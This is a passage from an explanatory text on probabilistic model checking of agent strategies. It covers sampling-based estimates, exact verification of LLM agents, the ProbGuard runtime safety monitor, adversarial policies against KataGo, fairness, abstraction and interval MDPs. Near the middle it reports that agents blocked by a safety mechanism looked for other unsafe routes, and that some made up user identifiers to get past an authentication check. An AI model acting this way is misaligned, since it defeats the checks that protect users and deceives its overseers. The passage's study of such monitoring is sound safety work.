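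2. It draws 20,000 new strategies and runs each 5 times, since a strategy with a probability of 0.2 causes harm about once in 5 runs. It keeps every strategy that has caused harm at least once. One with a true probability of 0.2 passes with probability 0.67, and one with a true probability of 1/91 passes with probability 0.05.
3. It divides a new budget equally among the remaining strategies and discards the half with the lowest shares of harmful runs. It repeats this until the remaining strategies have enough runs for the required confidence.

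In the early rounds, the program tests many strategies roughly, and in the later ones it tests a few precisely.

The method worked well on several standard models. One was a wireless network protocol in which messages sent at the same time collide and must be resent. D'Argenio and colleagues estimated the largest and smallest probabilities of a second collision within various time limits, and the estimates were very close to the true values. Each estimate took 1.2 million runs, compared with about 270 million for the earlier method, which ran each of 4,000 strategies 67,937 times.

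In another model, a virus spreads through a computer network and has to cross a layer of barrier nodes to reach its target. If the virus picks its next node at random, the model is a Markov chain with a single probability of infection. D'Argenio and colleagues treated the choice as non-deterministic, so the maximum probability of infection covers a virus that chooses its route cleverly. Their estimates of the maximum were at most 0.0083 too high, and those of the minimum were at most 0.0070 too low. Each estimate took one to two minutes on 64 processor cores.

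Sampling also works on models that are too large for exact methods. D'Argenio and colleagues estimated the minimum probability that six tourists, each following a simple protocol, would agree on a meeting place within a time limit. The model has about 5 × 10^16 states, but the true values are known from smaller versions. For two time limits, the estimates were 0.496 and 0.745, compared with true values of 0.5 and 0.75.

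### What the confidence level covers

The confidence level applies only to the strategies in the sample. If the highest of 300 estimates is 0.12, the analyst can be confident that some sampled strategy causes harm with a probability of about 0.12, but a strategy outside the sample may cause harm with certainty. D'Argenio and colleagues say that their confidence bounds imply nothing about the distance to the true extremes, and they report a failure on models of a self-stabilising algorithm, which should return a network to a correct state after a fault. The estimates for these models missed the true extremes by more than the specified error.

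A sampled maximum above the safety threshold is therefore evidence that the system is unsafe, but a maximum below it does not show that the system is safe. Ordinary value iteration has the same weakness, but the analyst can add an upper bound to it, which sampling does not provide.

How likely the sample is to contain a nearly worst strategy depends on how common such strategies are. Let p be the share of strategies that come close to the maximum, and let q be their average probability of harm. If the analyst tests M strategies with N runs each, D'Argenio and colleagues give the probability of seeing at least one harmful run under a nearly worst strategy as

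(1 − (1 − p)^M) × (1 − (1 − q)^N).

The first factor can be tiny even in a small model. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and at each step an agent either performs or skips a safety check. Harm is certain if the agent skips all 20 checks and impossible otherwise. Pmax is 1, but only one strategy in 2^20 skips every check, so the uniform random strategy and the mean over all strategies both give a probability of harm of about 0.000001. The probability that a sample of 20,000 strategies includes a harmful one is only 0.019. Raising it to 0.95 would take a sample of about 3.1 million strategies, and each additional check would double that number. Value iteration would find the maximum almost immediately, because the model needs only a few dozen states.

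D'Argenio and colleagues reply that nearly optimal strategies do not seem to be rare in standard case studies, and that it is even easier to construct models that exact methods cannot handle. Three independent counters that each run from 0 to 1,000 produce a billion states, which was typically too many for the hardware of 2014. Exact computation therefore works poorly on models with too many states, and sampling works poorly on models where harm requires a long series of specific choices.

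### Checking a fixed language model exactly

A language model that chooses an agent's actions is also a strategy, and if the MDP is small enough, a model checker can analyse the induced Markov chain exactly. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built a tool for this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Starting from the initial state, the tool describes the state in a prompt, sends it to the language model and translates the answer into an action. It then adds the states that this action can lead to and repeats the process for each new state, so the chain contains only states that the language model's choices can reach. The model checker Storm then computes the probability of harm.

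Gross and colleagues tested five small open language models on three tasks. In one task, an agent has to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 cells with four holes, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the models fell into a hole with probabilities between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for an agent that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning.

The fifth language model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of harm of 0, but its chain contains only four states, too few to connect the start to the goal. The number of transitions fits an agent that always tries to move up and so never leaves the top row. Like the agent that waits forever, it avoids harm but cannot complete the task, so the probability of harm needs to be read together with the probability of success.

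The results are exact, but only for one strategy. Language models normally sample their words at random, which makes them randomised strategies. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. A different seed could produce a different deterministic strategy, much as a different integer can in the method of Legay and colleagues. The prompt and the program that interprets the answers are also part of the strategy. For example, the tool may substitute a default action when the answer is not a valid one.

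The tool also handles only memoryless strategies, since each prompt describes just the current state. Most practical agents keep a record of their earlier steps, and adding this record to the state would make the number of states grow rapidly. Querying the language model is also slow. One small reasoning model took more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

### Chains learned from traces

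For most deployed agents, nobody has written down an MDP. An alternative is to estimate a Markov chain from recorded runs of the agent, called traces. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses such a chain to monitor agents while they work.

An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain. The program counts the transitions between these states in the traces and turns the counts into probabilities. While the agent runs, the program looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the program stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

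In simulated household tasks without the monitor, an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini acted unsafely in 40.6 per cent of cases and completed 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Wang and Wei set θ to 0.9. When the monitor stopped the agent, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6 per cent, but the agent completed only 10.4 per cent of the tasks. When the monitor issued a warning instead, the agent acted unsafely in 14.1 per cent of cases and completed 47.7 per cent of the tasks.

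Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on a driving system. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance. With θ = 0.7, it gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds before a collision, but also raised an alarm on every safe run.

Wang and Wei estimated the probabilities from only 30 traces per scenario. By their own calculation, an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would require 185 to 1,016 traces for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. They say they aimed to test whether the warnings are useful, not to certify the chains.

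With so few traces, the treatment of unseen events matters a great deal. If the automated agent's true probability of harm is 0.05, there is a 21 per cent chance that 30 traces contain no harm, and simple counting would then estimate the probability as 0. For the household tasks, Wang and Wei add 1 to the count of every physically possible transition, which can instead overestimate harm. Suppose the traces contain three faults and the agent repaired them all. From *fault*, the chain can go to *working*, *done* or *harm*, so the adjusted counts are 4, 1 and 1. The estimated probability of going straight from *fault* to *harm* is therefore 1/6, although the true value for an agent that always repairs is 0.1.

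Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a primary threat to their results. Under this assumption, the chain gives the same probabilities for all agents in the same state, whatever they did before. Suppose a quarter of a fleet follows each of the automated agent's four memoryless deterministic strategies, and an analyst combines their traces into a single chain. With enough data, the chain gives the correct overall probability of harm, 0.0809, but it can still be wrong about the particular agent it is used to monitor. In *fault*, it gives a probability of about 0.31 for every agent. But an agent that has already repaired one fault in the current run belongs to the half of the fleet that always repairs, and the average probability of harm in *fault* for that half is about 0.15. For an agent that always chooses *continue*, the probability is 0.5.

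A learned chain also mixes the agent's choices with their outcomes, so its probabilities may no longer apply if the owner changes the prompt or the language model. Nor can the chain be used to compute Pmax, because it does not record which actions were available. An MDP separates choice from chance, so the analyst could at least compute the worst combination of the actions seen so far, but actions the agent has never tried would still be missing.

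AgentGuard, another monitor, learns an MDP while the agent runs and checks the MDP's probabilities with a model checker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Of its 38 selected studies, only ProbGuard applies probabilistic model checking to an agent's plans, and AgentGuard is the only other example the survey names. The survey omits the tool of Gross and colleagues, but the field is clearly still small.

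Dantas and colleagues also point out that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may involve hundreds. They add that methods that check an agent before deployment need a complete, finite map of its possible steps, but most deployed agents plan as they go.

Blocking actions may also change an observed strategy. In an experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe, a safety mechanism intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, they looked for other unsafe routes, and some made up user identifiers to get past an authentication check. An analyst who removed the blocked actions from the old traces and recalculated the probability of harm would have missed this change in behaviour.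 Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

### When an opponent looks for the worst case

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than the best humans, is a well-known example of a system with excellent average results and a very bad worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept a version of KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. Because KataGo's strategy is fixed, its replies are part of the environment, and the game becomes an MDP in which only the opponent makes choices. Training the opponent amounts to searching for the strategy that maximises KataGo's probability of losing.

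The trained opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by luring it into a type of position that KataGo misjudged, in which KataGo's stones form a large ring that the opponent can surround and capture. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

This weakness almost never showed up in ordinary games, because ordinary opponents rarely create the positions that expose it. Sampling more of these games would have made the estimate of KataGo's average performance more precise, but it would not have made the weakness much easier to find.

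Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried to remove it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), they tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, repeated training against new opponents, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood known attacks. But when they trained new opponents against the defended programs, every defence failed, mostly to new variants of the same ring-shaped trap. A test against only the old opponents would have measured performance against a few fixed strategies, and some of the defended programs would have passed as safe.

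## Why the worst case can be unrealistic

The program that beat KataGo was actually built, so its wins exposed a real weakness. But when a model checker computes Pmax, the strategy that achieves it may be one that nothing in the real system could follow. The strategy may use information that no real decision-maker could have, keep part of the system waiting forever, use choices that exist only in a simplified model, or depend on probabilities that could not all hold at once. An analyst may then reject a safe system because Pmax is too high.

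### Strategies that see hidden facts

A strategy can react to anything the model records, including information that the real decision-maker cannot see. Giro and D'Argenio give an example in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, in which one man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. The state after the toss includes the side on which the coin landed, so one strategy guesses heads after heads and tails after tails. Pmax for a correct guess is therefore 1, although a guesser who cannot see the coin is right with probability 1/2. Over n rounds, this strategy still wins every round with probability 1, while the real guesser does so with probability 2^-n, or about 0.001 for ten rounds. The contestant who always wins the car in the Monty Hall MDP also uses information that a real contestant would not have.

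The automated agent can have this problem too. Suppose half of all faults are minor and half are serious, and the agent cannot tell which kind it has. After a serious fault *continue* always leads to *harm*, and after a minor one it always leads to *done*, so its overall chance of harm is still 0.5. *Repair* works as before on both kinds. The real agent can do nothing new, and its maximum is still 0.2. But if the analyst gives the two kinds of fault separate states, a strategy can choose *continue* after serious faults and *repair* after minor ones, which gives it another chance to cause harm later. Let f now be the average value over the two kinds of fault. Then

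w = 0.4f and f = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9w) = 0.55 + 0.45w,

so the computed Pmax is about 0.268.

The computed Pmin is also wrong. A strategy that repairs only serious faults gives w = 0.1f and f = 0.05 + 0.45w, so w is about 0.0052, less than half the true minimum of 1/91. This error is more dangerous than a Pmax that is too high, because an owner who wants to keep harm below 0.008 will conclude that a suitable strategy exists, when there is none that the agent can follow.

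Sometimes the analyst can repair the model by delaying the random draw. If the coin toss comes after the guess, the guess cannot depend on it, and Pmax is 1/2. Likewise, the agent's original model has only one *fault* state and gives the correct maximum of 0.2. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, compare two processes that differ only in the timing of the draw. Each process receives a 0 or a 1 but accepts only one of them, picked at random. If it picks after receiving the value, it accepts with probability at most 1/2. If it picks beforehand, a strategy can use the pick to deliver the matching value, and the maximum is 1. If the pick is private, the two processes ought to be equivalent.

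Delaying the draw is impossible if other parts of the system act on the outcome immediately. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi give an example in which a receiver accepts a message from one of two senders, chosen at random, and then emits a signal. The signal is the same in both cases, so an observer should not learn who the sender was. Two attackers are waiting for the signal, but only one can receive it. A strategy that sees the receiver's random choice can give the signal to the first attacker if the first sender succeeded, and to the second attacker otherwise. The strategy then leaks the sender's identity through the order of events to anyone who sees which attacker responds.

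Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prevent this by attaching labels to the steps of each process. In its simplest form, their scheduler is a list of labels that determines which step comes next. If both outcomes of a random choice continue with the same labels, the list cannot depend on the outcome. The modeller therefore has to decide which choices are visible to the scheduler, and a mistake in the labels can hide a real leak.

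They apply the method to the dining cryptographers, an anonymity protocol that Katoen (2018) also uses as an example in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. A group of cryptographers wants to know whether one of them or their master paid for dinner, without revealing which cryptographer did. Each tosses a coin, shows it only to the neighbour on the right, and announces whether the two coins they can see agree. A cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. The number of "agree" announcements reveals whether a cryptographer paid, but each combination of announcements is equally likely whichever cryptographer it was. A strategy that sees everything, including who paid, can still expose the payer by always letting that person announce first.

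Giro and D'Argenio restrict the strategies themselves. In a *distributed* strategy, each component makes its own choices based only on what it has observed. If ρ_i is the part of the history ρ that component i can observe, the strategy for the whole system is the product of the local ones:

σ(ρ)(a_1, …, a_n) = σ_1(ρ_1)(a_1) × … × σ_n(ρ_n)(a_n).

The guesser observes the same history after heads as after tails, so the guess has the same distribution in both cases and is correct with probability 1/2.

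### The cost of hiding information

A strategy with partial information must rely on probabilities for the facts it cannot see and update them with experience. Suppose each machine permanently has either minor or serious faults, with equal probability, and a repair causes harm with probability 0.2 if the faults are serious and never if they are minor. After one harmless repair, the probability that the machine's faults are serious falls from 0.5 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. After two, it is about 0.39. The best next action may depend on this probability. This kind of model is usually called a partially observable MDP. The argument that memoryless strategies are enough no longer works, because two histories that end in the same visible state can justify different choices.

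Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a set of states over distributed strategies, or even approximate it to within a given error. Their proof uses *probabilistic finite automata*, machines that read a sequence of letters and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the letter. They build a system in which one component picks the letters and another moves the automaton accordingly. The first component's choices can depend only on its own past letters, not on the automaton's state, so a deterministic strategy for it is a fixed sequence of letters. The maximum probability of reaching the accepting state is therefore the highest probability with which the automaton accepts any sequence.

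Madani, Hanks and Condon had already shown that no algorithm can approximate this number to within 0.3. Suppose an automaton is guaranteed either to accept some sequence with probability above 0.9 or to accept no sequence with probability above 0.1. No algorithm can always tell which is the case. An algorithm that approximated the maximum acceptance probability to within 0.3 could tell, because its answer would be above 0.6 in the first case and at most 0.4 in the second.

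Giro and D'Argenio show that allowing random local choices does not change the maximum probability of reaching the target, so it does not make the problem easier. For any distributed strategy and any number of steps N, some deterministic distributed strategy is at least as likely to reach the target within N steps. Their 2009 paper, *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems*, extends the result from reaching a target to all events that have a well-defined probability.

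The result for N steps also lets an analyst approach the maximum from below. A deterministic strategy can behave in only finitely many ways during the first N steps, so a program can in principle try them all and then increase N. The best value found rises towards the true maximum, but no general method can determine how far below it that value is. If the maximum measures harm, the search can therefore understate the worst case, as ordinary value iteration can. Considering only memoryless strategies makes the search finite, but Giro and D'Argenio cite a proof by Luca de Alfaro that the problem is then NP-hard.

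In practice, one can instead compute an upper bound between the distributed maximum and the unrestricted one. The unrestricted Pmax is itself such a bound and takes only polynomial time to compute. In *On the verification of Probabilistic I/O Automata with unspecified rates*, Giro and D'Argenio give an algorithm for a tighter bound for a class of distributed systems in which the relative speeds of the components are unknown. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* instead uses counterexamples from an ordinary model checker to improve the bounds gradually. The minimum may be easier to handle, because Giro and D'Argenio could not carry their proof over to it, and *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) presents a way to approximate it for these automata.

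### Strategies that keep a component waiting forever

With the extra action *wait*, the agent's Pmin of success was 0, because a strategy could choose *wait* forever. If *wait* means that the operating system gives the processor to another program, this strategy is unrealistic, because most operating systems eventually run the agent again.

A *fairness* assumption excludes such strategies. Crouzen, Hahn and colleagues write in *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* that *weak fairness* requires a continuously available action to occur infinitely often. *Strong fairness* requires this of every action that is available infinitely often, even if it is sometimes unavailable in between. Both conditions restrict only infinite runs, so a fair strategy may wait for any finite time.

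Applied to each action in each state, strong fairness changes the agent's results as follows.

| Event | Pmin, all strategies | Pmin, fair strategies |
|---|---|---|
| the job ends, in *done*, or *harm* | 0 | 1 |
| the job ends in *done* | 0 | 0.8 |

In a fair run, an agent that returned to *working* infinitely often would have to choose *careful* infinitely often. Each time, it would have a 0.9 chance of finishing, so the probability that it returns forever is 0. Fair runs therefore end with probability 1, and the minimum probability of success is 1 minus the maximum probability of harm, or 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

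This calculation also works for other models. Under the same assumption, every run eventually reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. A tool can find these unreachable-target states from the graph, compute the maximum probability of reaching them, and subtract it from 1. For the agent, the only such state is *harm*.

Fairness does not lower Pmax of harm. The most harmful strategy, *fast* followed by *continue*, is already fair because it visits each state at most once. In general, a strategy can behave as harmfully as possible for the first million steps and be fair from then on, so the supremum over fair strategies is the same as over all strategies. Fairness is useful for requirements that something good eventually happens. *Model Checking for a Probabilistic Branching Time Logic with Fairness* (Baier and Kwiatkowska, 1998) notes that some of these requirements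 cannot be established without it. The paper's example of a typical requirement is that every request is eventually granted with at least a certain probability. It defines a temporal logic with one standard interpretation and two in which requirements range only over fair behaviour, and gives an algorithm for checking the requirements.

### When ordinary fairness is too weak

Even a strongly fair strategy can behave in ways that no real system would. Crouzen and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm in which the nodes of a network compute their distances to a root node. Each node adds the length of the connection to each neighbour's current estimate and keeps the smallest sum. If no errors occur, strong fairness guarantees that all estimates eventually become correct.

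Now suppose each update has a small chance of corrupting the node's estimate. A strategy can wait until one node has found its correct distance and then run that node repeatedly until an error occurs. With probability 1, this happens in finite time and the other nodes can then run, so the strategy is strongly fair. But it can prevent all the nodes from ever being correct at the same time, so the worst-case probability of success is 0.

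Crouzen and colleagues therefore extend *bounded fairness* to MDPs. The number of steps from one turn of a process to its next must lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Suppose there are four processes, a, b, c and d, with L = 2 and U = 5. After the sequence a, b, a, the next two steps must go to c and d, in either order, because neither has run yet and only two of the first five steps remain.

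A similar limit helps the automated agent meet deadlines. If it must finish within ten steps, Pmin for success is still 0 under ordinary fairness, because a fair strategy may choose *wait* ten times before starting work. If the agent can wait at most three times in a row, Pmin is 0.8. The worst strategy waits three times and then chooses *fast* and *continue*. Choosing *repair* instead of *continue* would leave time for another attempt, even after three more waits, and make success slightly more likely.

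Crouzen and colleagues computed the long-run share of time that the distance algorithm with four nodes and a leader election algorithm with five nodes spend in a correct state. They compared bounded fairness with two common simplifications, a fixed order that repeats forever and the uniform random strategy.

| Which process goes next | Distances, min to max | Leader election, min to max |
|---|---|---|
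| bounded fair, wide limits | 0.554 to 0.904 (2 to 6 steps) | 0.128 to 0.891 (3 to 7 steps) |
| bounded fair, narrow limits | 0.666 to 0.820 (3 to 5 steps) | 0.336 to 0.848 (4 to 6 steps) |
| fixed repeating order | 0.743 to 0.754 | 0.764 to 0.780 |
| uniform random | 0.744 | 0.760 |

The order can matter even though the two simplifications give closely matching results. If the nodes' speeds may differ only moderately, the elected leader could be in place for as little as 13 per cent of the time. Crouzen and colleagues consider both simplifications unrealistic. A fixed order requires perfectly synchronised clocks, while the uniform random strategy can let a process run several times in a row or leave it idle for a very long time.

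Bounded fairness makes the model larger, because each state must record how long ago every process last ran. With n processes, the number of states can grow by a factor of about U^(n+1). The factor is 7,776 for the four nodes with U = 6 and 117,649 for the five nodes with U = 7, although many of these combinations never occur. The analyst also needs evidence for the limits. Crouzen and colleagues are thinking of networks of nearly identical devices, such as sensors, whose clocks drift apart slightly.

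### Choices that exist only in the abstraction

When a model is too large to check, an analyst can often shrink it by merging similar states into blocks. If the merged states behave differently, the smaller model cannot specify which of them the system is in.

Suppose *repair* is blocked, and the danger of *continue* depends on how the fault arose. *Continue* leads to *harm* with probability 0.5 after a fault under *careful*, which suggests that something is badly wrong, but only 0.2 after a fault under *fast*, which is usually a harmless slip. The overall probability of *harm* is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 under *careful* and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 under *fast*, so the true Pmin is 0.05 and the true Pmax is 0.08.

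If the analyst merges the two kinds of fault, a strategy in the smaller model can choose *fast*, which makes a fault likely, and then treat the fault as the dangerous kind. This gives a Pmax of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A strategy can also choose *careful* and treat the fault as a slip, which lowers Pmin to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Both results are safe outer bounds, but the analyst cannot tell whether these extreme values come from the real system or from the merging.

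*Game-based abstraction* gives the real choices and the added ones to different players. One player picks *careful* or *fast*, and the other decides which kind of fault has occurred. To bound Pmax, the analyst lets the first player maximise harm and solves the game twice, once with the second player minimising harm and once with it maximising harm. The true value lies between the two results, because the second player can settle the added choice in the same way as the real system. For Pmin, the first player minimises harm in both games.

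| | Added choices reduce harm | True value | Added choices increase harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pmax(*harm*) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Pmin(*harm*) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The bounds of 0.08 and 0.2 show, without a larger model, that the system is safe with a threshold of 0.25 and unsafe with a threshold of 0.05. They don't determine whether it is safe with a threshold of 0.1, so the analyst has to refine the abstraction. The two solutions for Pmax show where to refine it. After *fast*, the second player treats the fault as a slip in one solution and as the dangerous kind in the other, so the program splits this block. In the refined model, both bounds are 0.08.

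*MeGARA* (Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of refinement for models that also include random waiting times. It combines game-based abstraction with *menu-based abstraction*, a variant that changes the order of the moves. In the original game, one player first picks a group of similar states within the block, and the other then picks an action available there. In the menu-based game, the first move is to pick an action available somewhere in the block, and the second is to pick the state. The menu-based game tends to be smaller because a block usually contains fewer different actions than different states.

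Braitling and colleagues report that their method significantly reduces the number of states. They needed this reduction because existing methods for their models could handle only a few thousand states. To save time, they start with low numerical precision and increase it as the abstraction improves. The method still has to solve a new game after every refinement. If nearly every detail affects the result, the program may keep splitting blocks until it has rebuilt most of the original model.

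### Probabilities chosen separately in every state

Suppose a controller sends a machine two messages, *start* and *stop*, over the same unreliable channel. Harm occurs if *start* arrives and *stop* does not. Each message arrives with the same unknown probability p, between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of harm is p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5.

An interval MDP treats the two arrival probabilities as independent, so its worst case combines a probability of 0.8 that *start* arrives with a probability of 0.8 that *stop* is lost. No channel can have both properties, and the resulting probability of 0.64 is more than twice the true maximum. The computed minimum is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while the true minimum is 0.16.

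In an interval MDP, we can take the minimum or maximum over strategies and, separately, over the unknown probabilities. *Uncertain Models*, a page of the PRISM manual, lists a query for each combination, with the strategy's extreme first. Suppose the automated agent's chance of a fault under *fast* is between 0.3 and 0.5, the chance of harm during a repair is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the other probabilities are as before.

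| Query | Strategy | Unknown probabilities | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pmaxmax | most harmful | most harmful | 0.25 |
| Pmaxmin | most harmful | least harmful | 0.15 |
| Pminmax | least harmful | most harmful | 1/46 ≈ 0.022 |
| Pminmin | least harmful | least harmful | ≈ 0.0055 |

The analyst needs Pmaxmax to guarantee a limit on harm whatever the agent does, while the owner needs Pminmax to find a strategy that is safe despite the uncertainty.

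Value iteration can compute these numbers with a small change. In every round, the program first picks the worst probabilities that each action's ranges allow. Suppose an action leads to *harm* with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, to *fault* with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and to *done* with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. The current values of these states are 1, 0.5 and 0. The program starts with the lower limits, which add up to 0.6, and assigns the remaining 0.4 to the worst states first. *Harm* gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit, and *fault* gets the other 0.2. The probabilities are then 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the action's value is 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

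The program can treat each action separately because one action's probabilities do not constrain those of any other. This condition is called *rectangularity*. Formally, the set of possible transition functions is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. The two messages violate this condition because a high probability for *start* implies a high probability for *stop*. An MDP with any set of possible transition functions, whether or not they come from intervals, is called a *robust MDP*.

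A weaker version of the condition requires independence between states but allows dependence between actions in the same state. Suppose action a leads to harm with probability p and action b with probability 1 − p, where p again lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the two probabilities were independent, harm could have probability 0.8 under both actions, and randomising would not help. But since both depend on the same p, a strategy that picks each action with probability 0.5 leads to harm with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is. A program that treats the actions separately will not find this strategy. Under the weaker condition, the controller may therefore need to randomise, which is never necessary for reachability in an ordinary MDP.

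If different states share unknown probabilities, the problem can become much harder. For example, a Markov chain can encode a logical formula made up of clauses such as "x or not y or z", all of which must be true. Each variable x has an unknown probability p_x between 0 and 1. The chain picks a clause at random and tests its parts in turn. A test of x succeeds with probability p_x and a test of "not x" with probability 1 − p_x. The chain reaches *satisfied* as soon as one test succeeds, and *failed* if none does. The maximum probability of *satisfied* is 1 exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, so computing this maximum is NP-hard even though the chain has no actions to choose. Under rectangularity, every test could succeed independently, and the computed maximum would be 1 for every formula.

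When there are only a few shared unknowns, the analyst can divide their ranges into pieces. The program treats the probabilities as independent within each piece, and the largest result over all pieces is a valid upper bound. For the two messages, splitting the range of p into [0.2, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.8] gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in both halves, down from 0.64. Pieces of width 0.1 give a bound of 0.3, and pieces of width 0.01 give 0.255. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of unknowns, and ten unknowns with six pieces each produce about 60 million separate problems.

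Memory may also help a strategy when states share an unknown probability. If the controller can send several test messages before *start*, the number that arrive is evidence about p and therefore about the chance that *stop* will arrive. In a rectangular model, the controller would learn nothing about later messages from the test messages.

### When the assumption behind a restriction fails

Some analysts keep the unrestricted worst case despite its pessimism because it still holds if the assumption behind a restriction is false. If the real system behaves in a way the restriction excludes, its probability of harm may exceed the restricted maximum, but it can't exceed the unrestricted maximum as long as the rest of the model is right.

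Even a small failure of an assumption can matter a great deal. If the guesser in the coin game sees the coin in half the rounds, the chance of a correct guess is 0.75 per round, and the chance of winning ten rounds in a row is about 0.056, nearly 58 times as high as the restricted analysis predicts. If the channel deteriorates between *start* and *stop*, the probability of harm can be as high as 0.64, so the bound of 0.25 is wrong. A fairness assumption fails if a process has crashed, because the process will not run again.

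This objection does not apply to game-based abstraction. Refining the abstraction excludes only combinations that the original model does not contain, so it requires no new assumption about the real system. The only reason to accept the coarser bound is the effort that refinement takes.

The unrestricted worst case can also give a bound too weak to be useful. Crouzen and colleagues recall that Dijkstra's work on mutual exclusion assumed nothing about the relative speeds of the computers. This was sensible for proving an algorithm correct. But when they ask how likely all processes are to enter their critical sections within a finite time, the same assumption gives a worst-case probability of 0. That lower bound is valid for any algorithm, so it cannot help an engineer choose between two.

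It therefore makes sense to compute the unrestricted value first. If it exceeds the threshold, the analyst can examine the strategy that attains it and ask what would prevent the real system from following it. For the agent with two kinds of fault, the unrestricted maximum was 0.268, but it fell to 0.2 when the agent did not know which kind of fault it had. An owner with a threshold of 0.25 is relying on the agent not knowing this, and should check that the agent cannot learn it from an error code or log entry.

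## Analyses between the worst case and the average

Excluding an unrealistic strategy from a worst-case analysis requires complete trust in the reason for excluding it. Other methods require less trust because they use knowledge of likely behaviour but allow for departures from it.

### Small departures from a known strategy

Suppose the owner has programmed the agent to choose *careful* and *repair*, but something sometimes overrides it. At each step, an adversary picks the action with probability ε, and the agent's own strategy picks it with probability 1 − ε. An adversary who wants harm will choose *fast* and *continue*, so the values of *working* and *fault* are

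w = (1 − ε) × 0.1f + ε × 0.4f
f = (1 − ε) × (0.1 + 0.9w) + ε × 0.5.

Inserting the second equation into the first gives

w = (0.1 + 0.3ε)(0.1 + 0.4ε) / (1 − 0.9(1 − ε)(0.1 + 0.3ε)).

| ε | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/91 ≈ 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0118 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 0.0845 |
| 1 | 0.2 |

As ε increases, the result rises from the value for the known strategy to Pmax. At ε = 0.5 it equals the value for the uniform random strategy, because each action then has probability 0.5. The owner can also start with a threshold and find which values of ε are safe. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent stays safe as long as ε is below about 0.57.

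Tessler, Efroni and Mannor introduced this model in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) to train robots that can cope with sudden interruptions, such as a push. They showed that the model is a special case of a robust MDP. In their experiments, training simulated robots against the adversary also improved performance when nothing interfered.

The safest strategy may depend on ε. Suppose the agent also has the earlier action *manual*, which has a 0.03 chance of harm. For small ε, *careful* is safer. Once ε exceeds about 0.41, an adversary intervenes so often after a fault that *manual* is safer.

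If the known strategy is random, the meaning of "departure" matters. Suppose the agent normally chooses *fast* with probability 0.3. An adversary with ε = 0.1 can raise this to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37. An analyst might instead allow any strategy whose action probabilities are within 0.1 of the known ones in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions). The probability of *fast* could then reach 0.4. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* that departures of the first kind always stay within the second limit, but the example shows that the second limit also allows strategies that the first kind of departure cannot produce.

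When actions are numbers, such as the force of a motor, the analyst can limit the size of departures instead of their frequency. Tessler and colleagues study an adversary that shifts every action slightly, and prove that the best strategy against it may have to randomise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses an adversary that adds a bounded disturbance to each action. *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems* (2021) keeps the strategy fixed and lets an attacker change the model's transition probabilities, but mentions attacks on the strategy itself as a possible extension.

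### Where ε comes from

Some departures from a strategy have physical causes with measurable frequencies. Liu and colleagues mention robots with faulty motors, and patients who refuse a recommended medicine, forget it or take too much.

An analyst may also estimate ε from logs. If none of 300 logged choices departs from *careful* and *repair*, ε is at most about 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, and the probability of harm is at most 0.0118. This estimate can fail in several ways.

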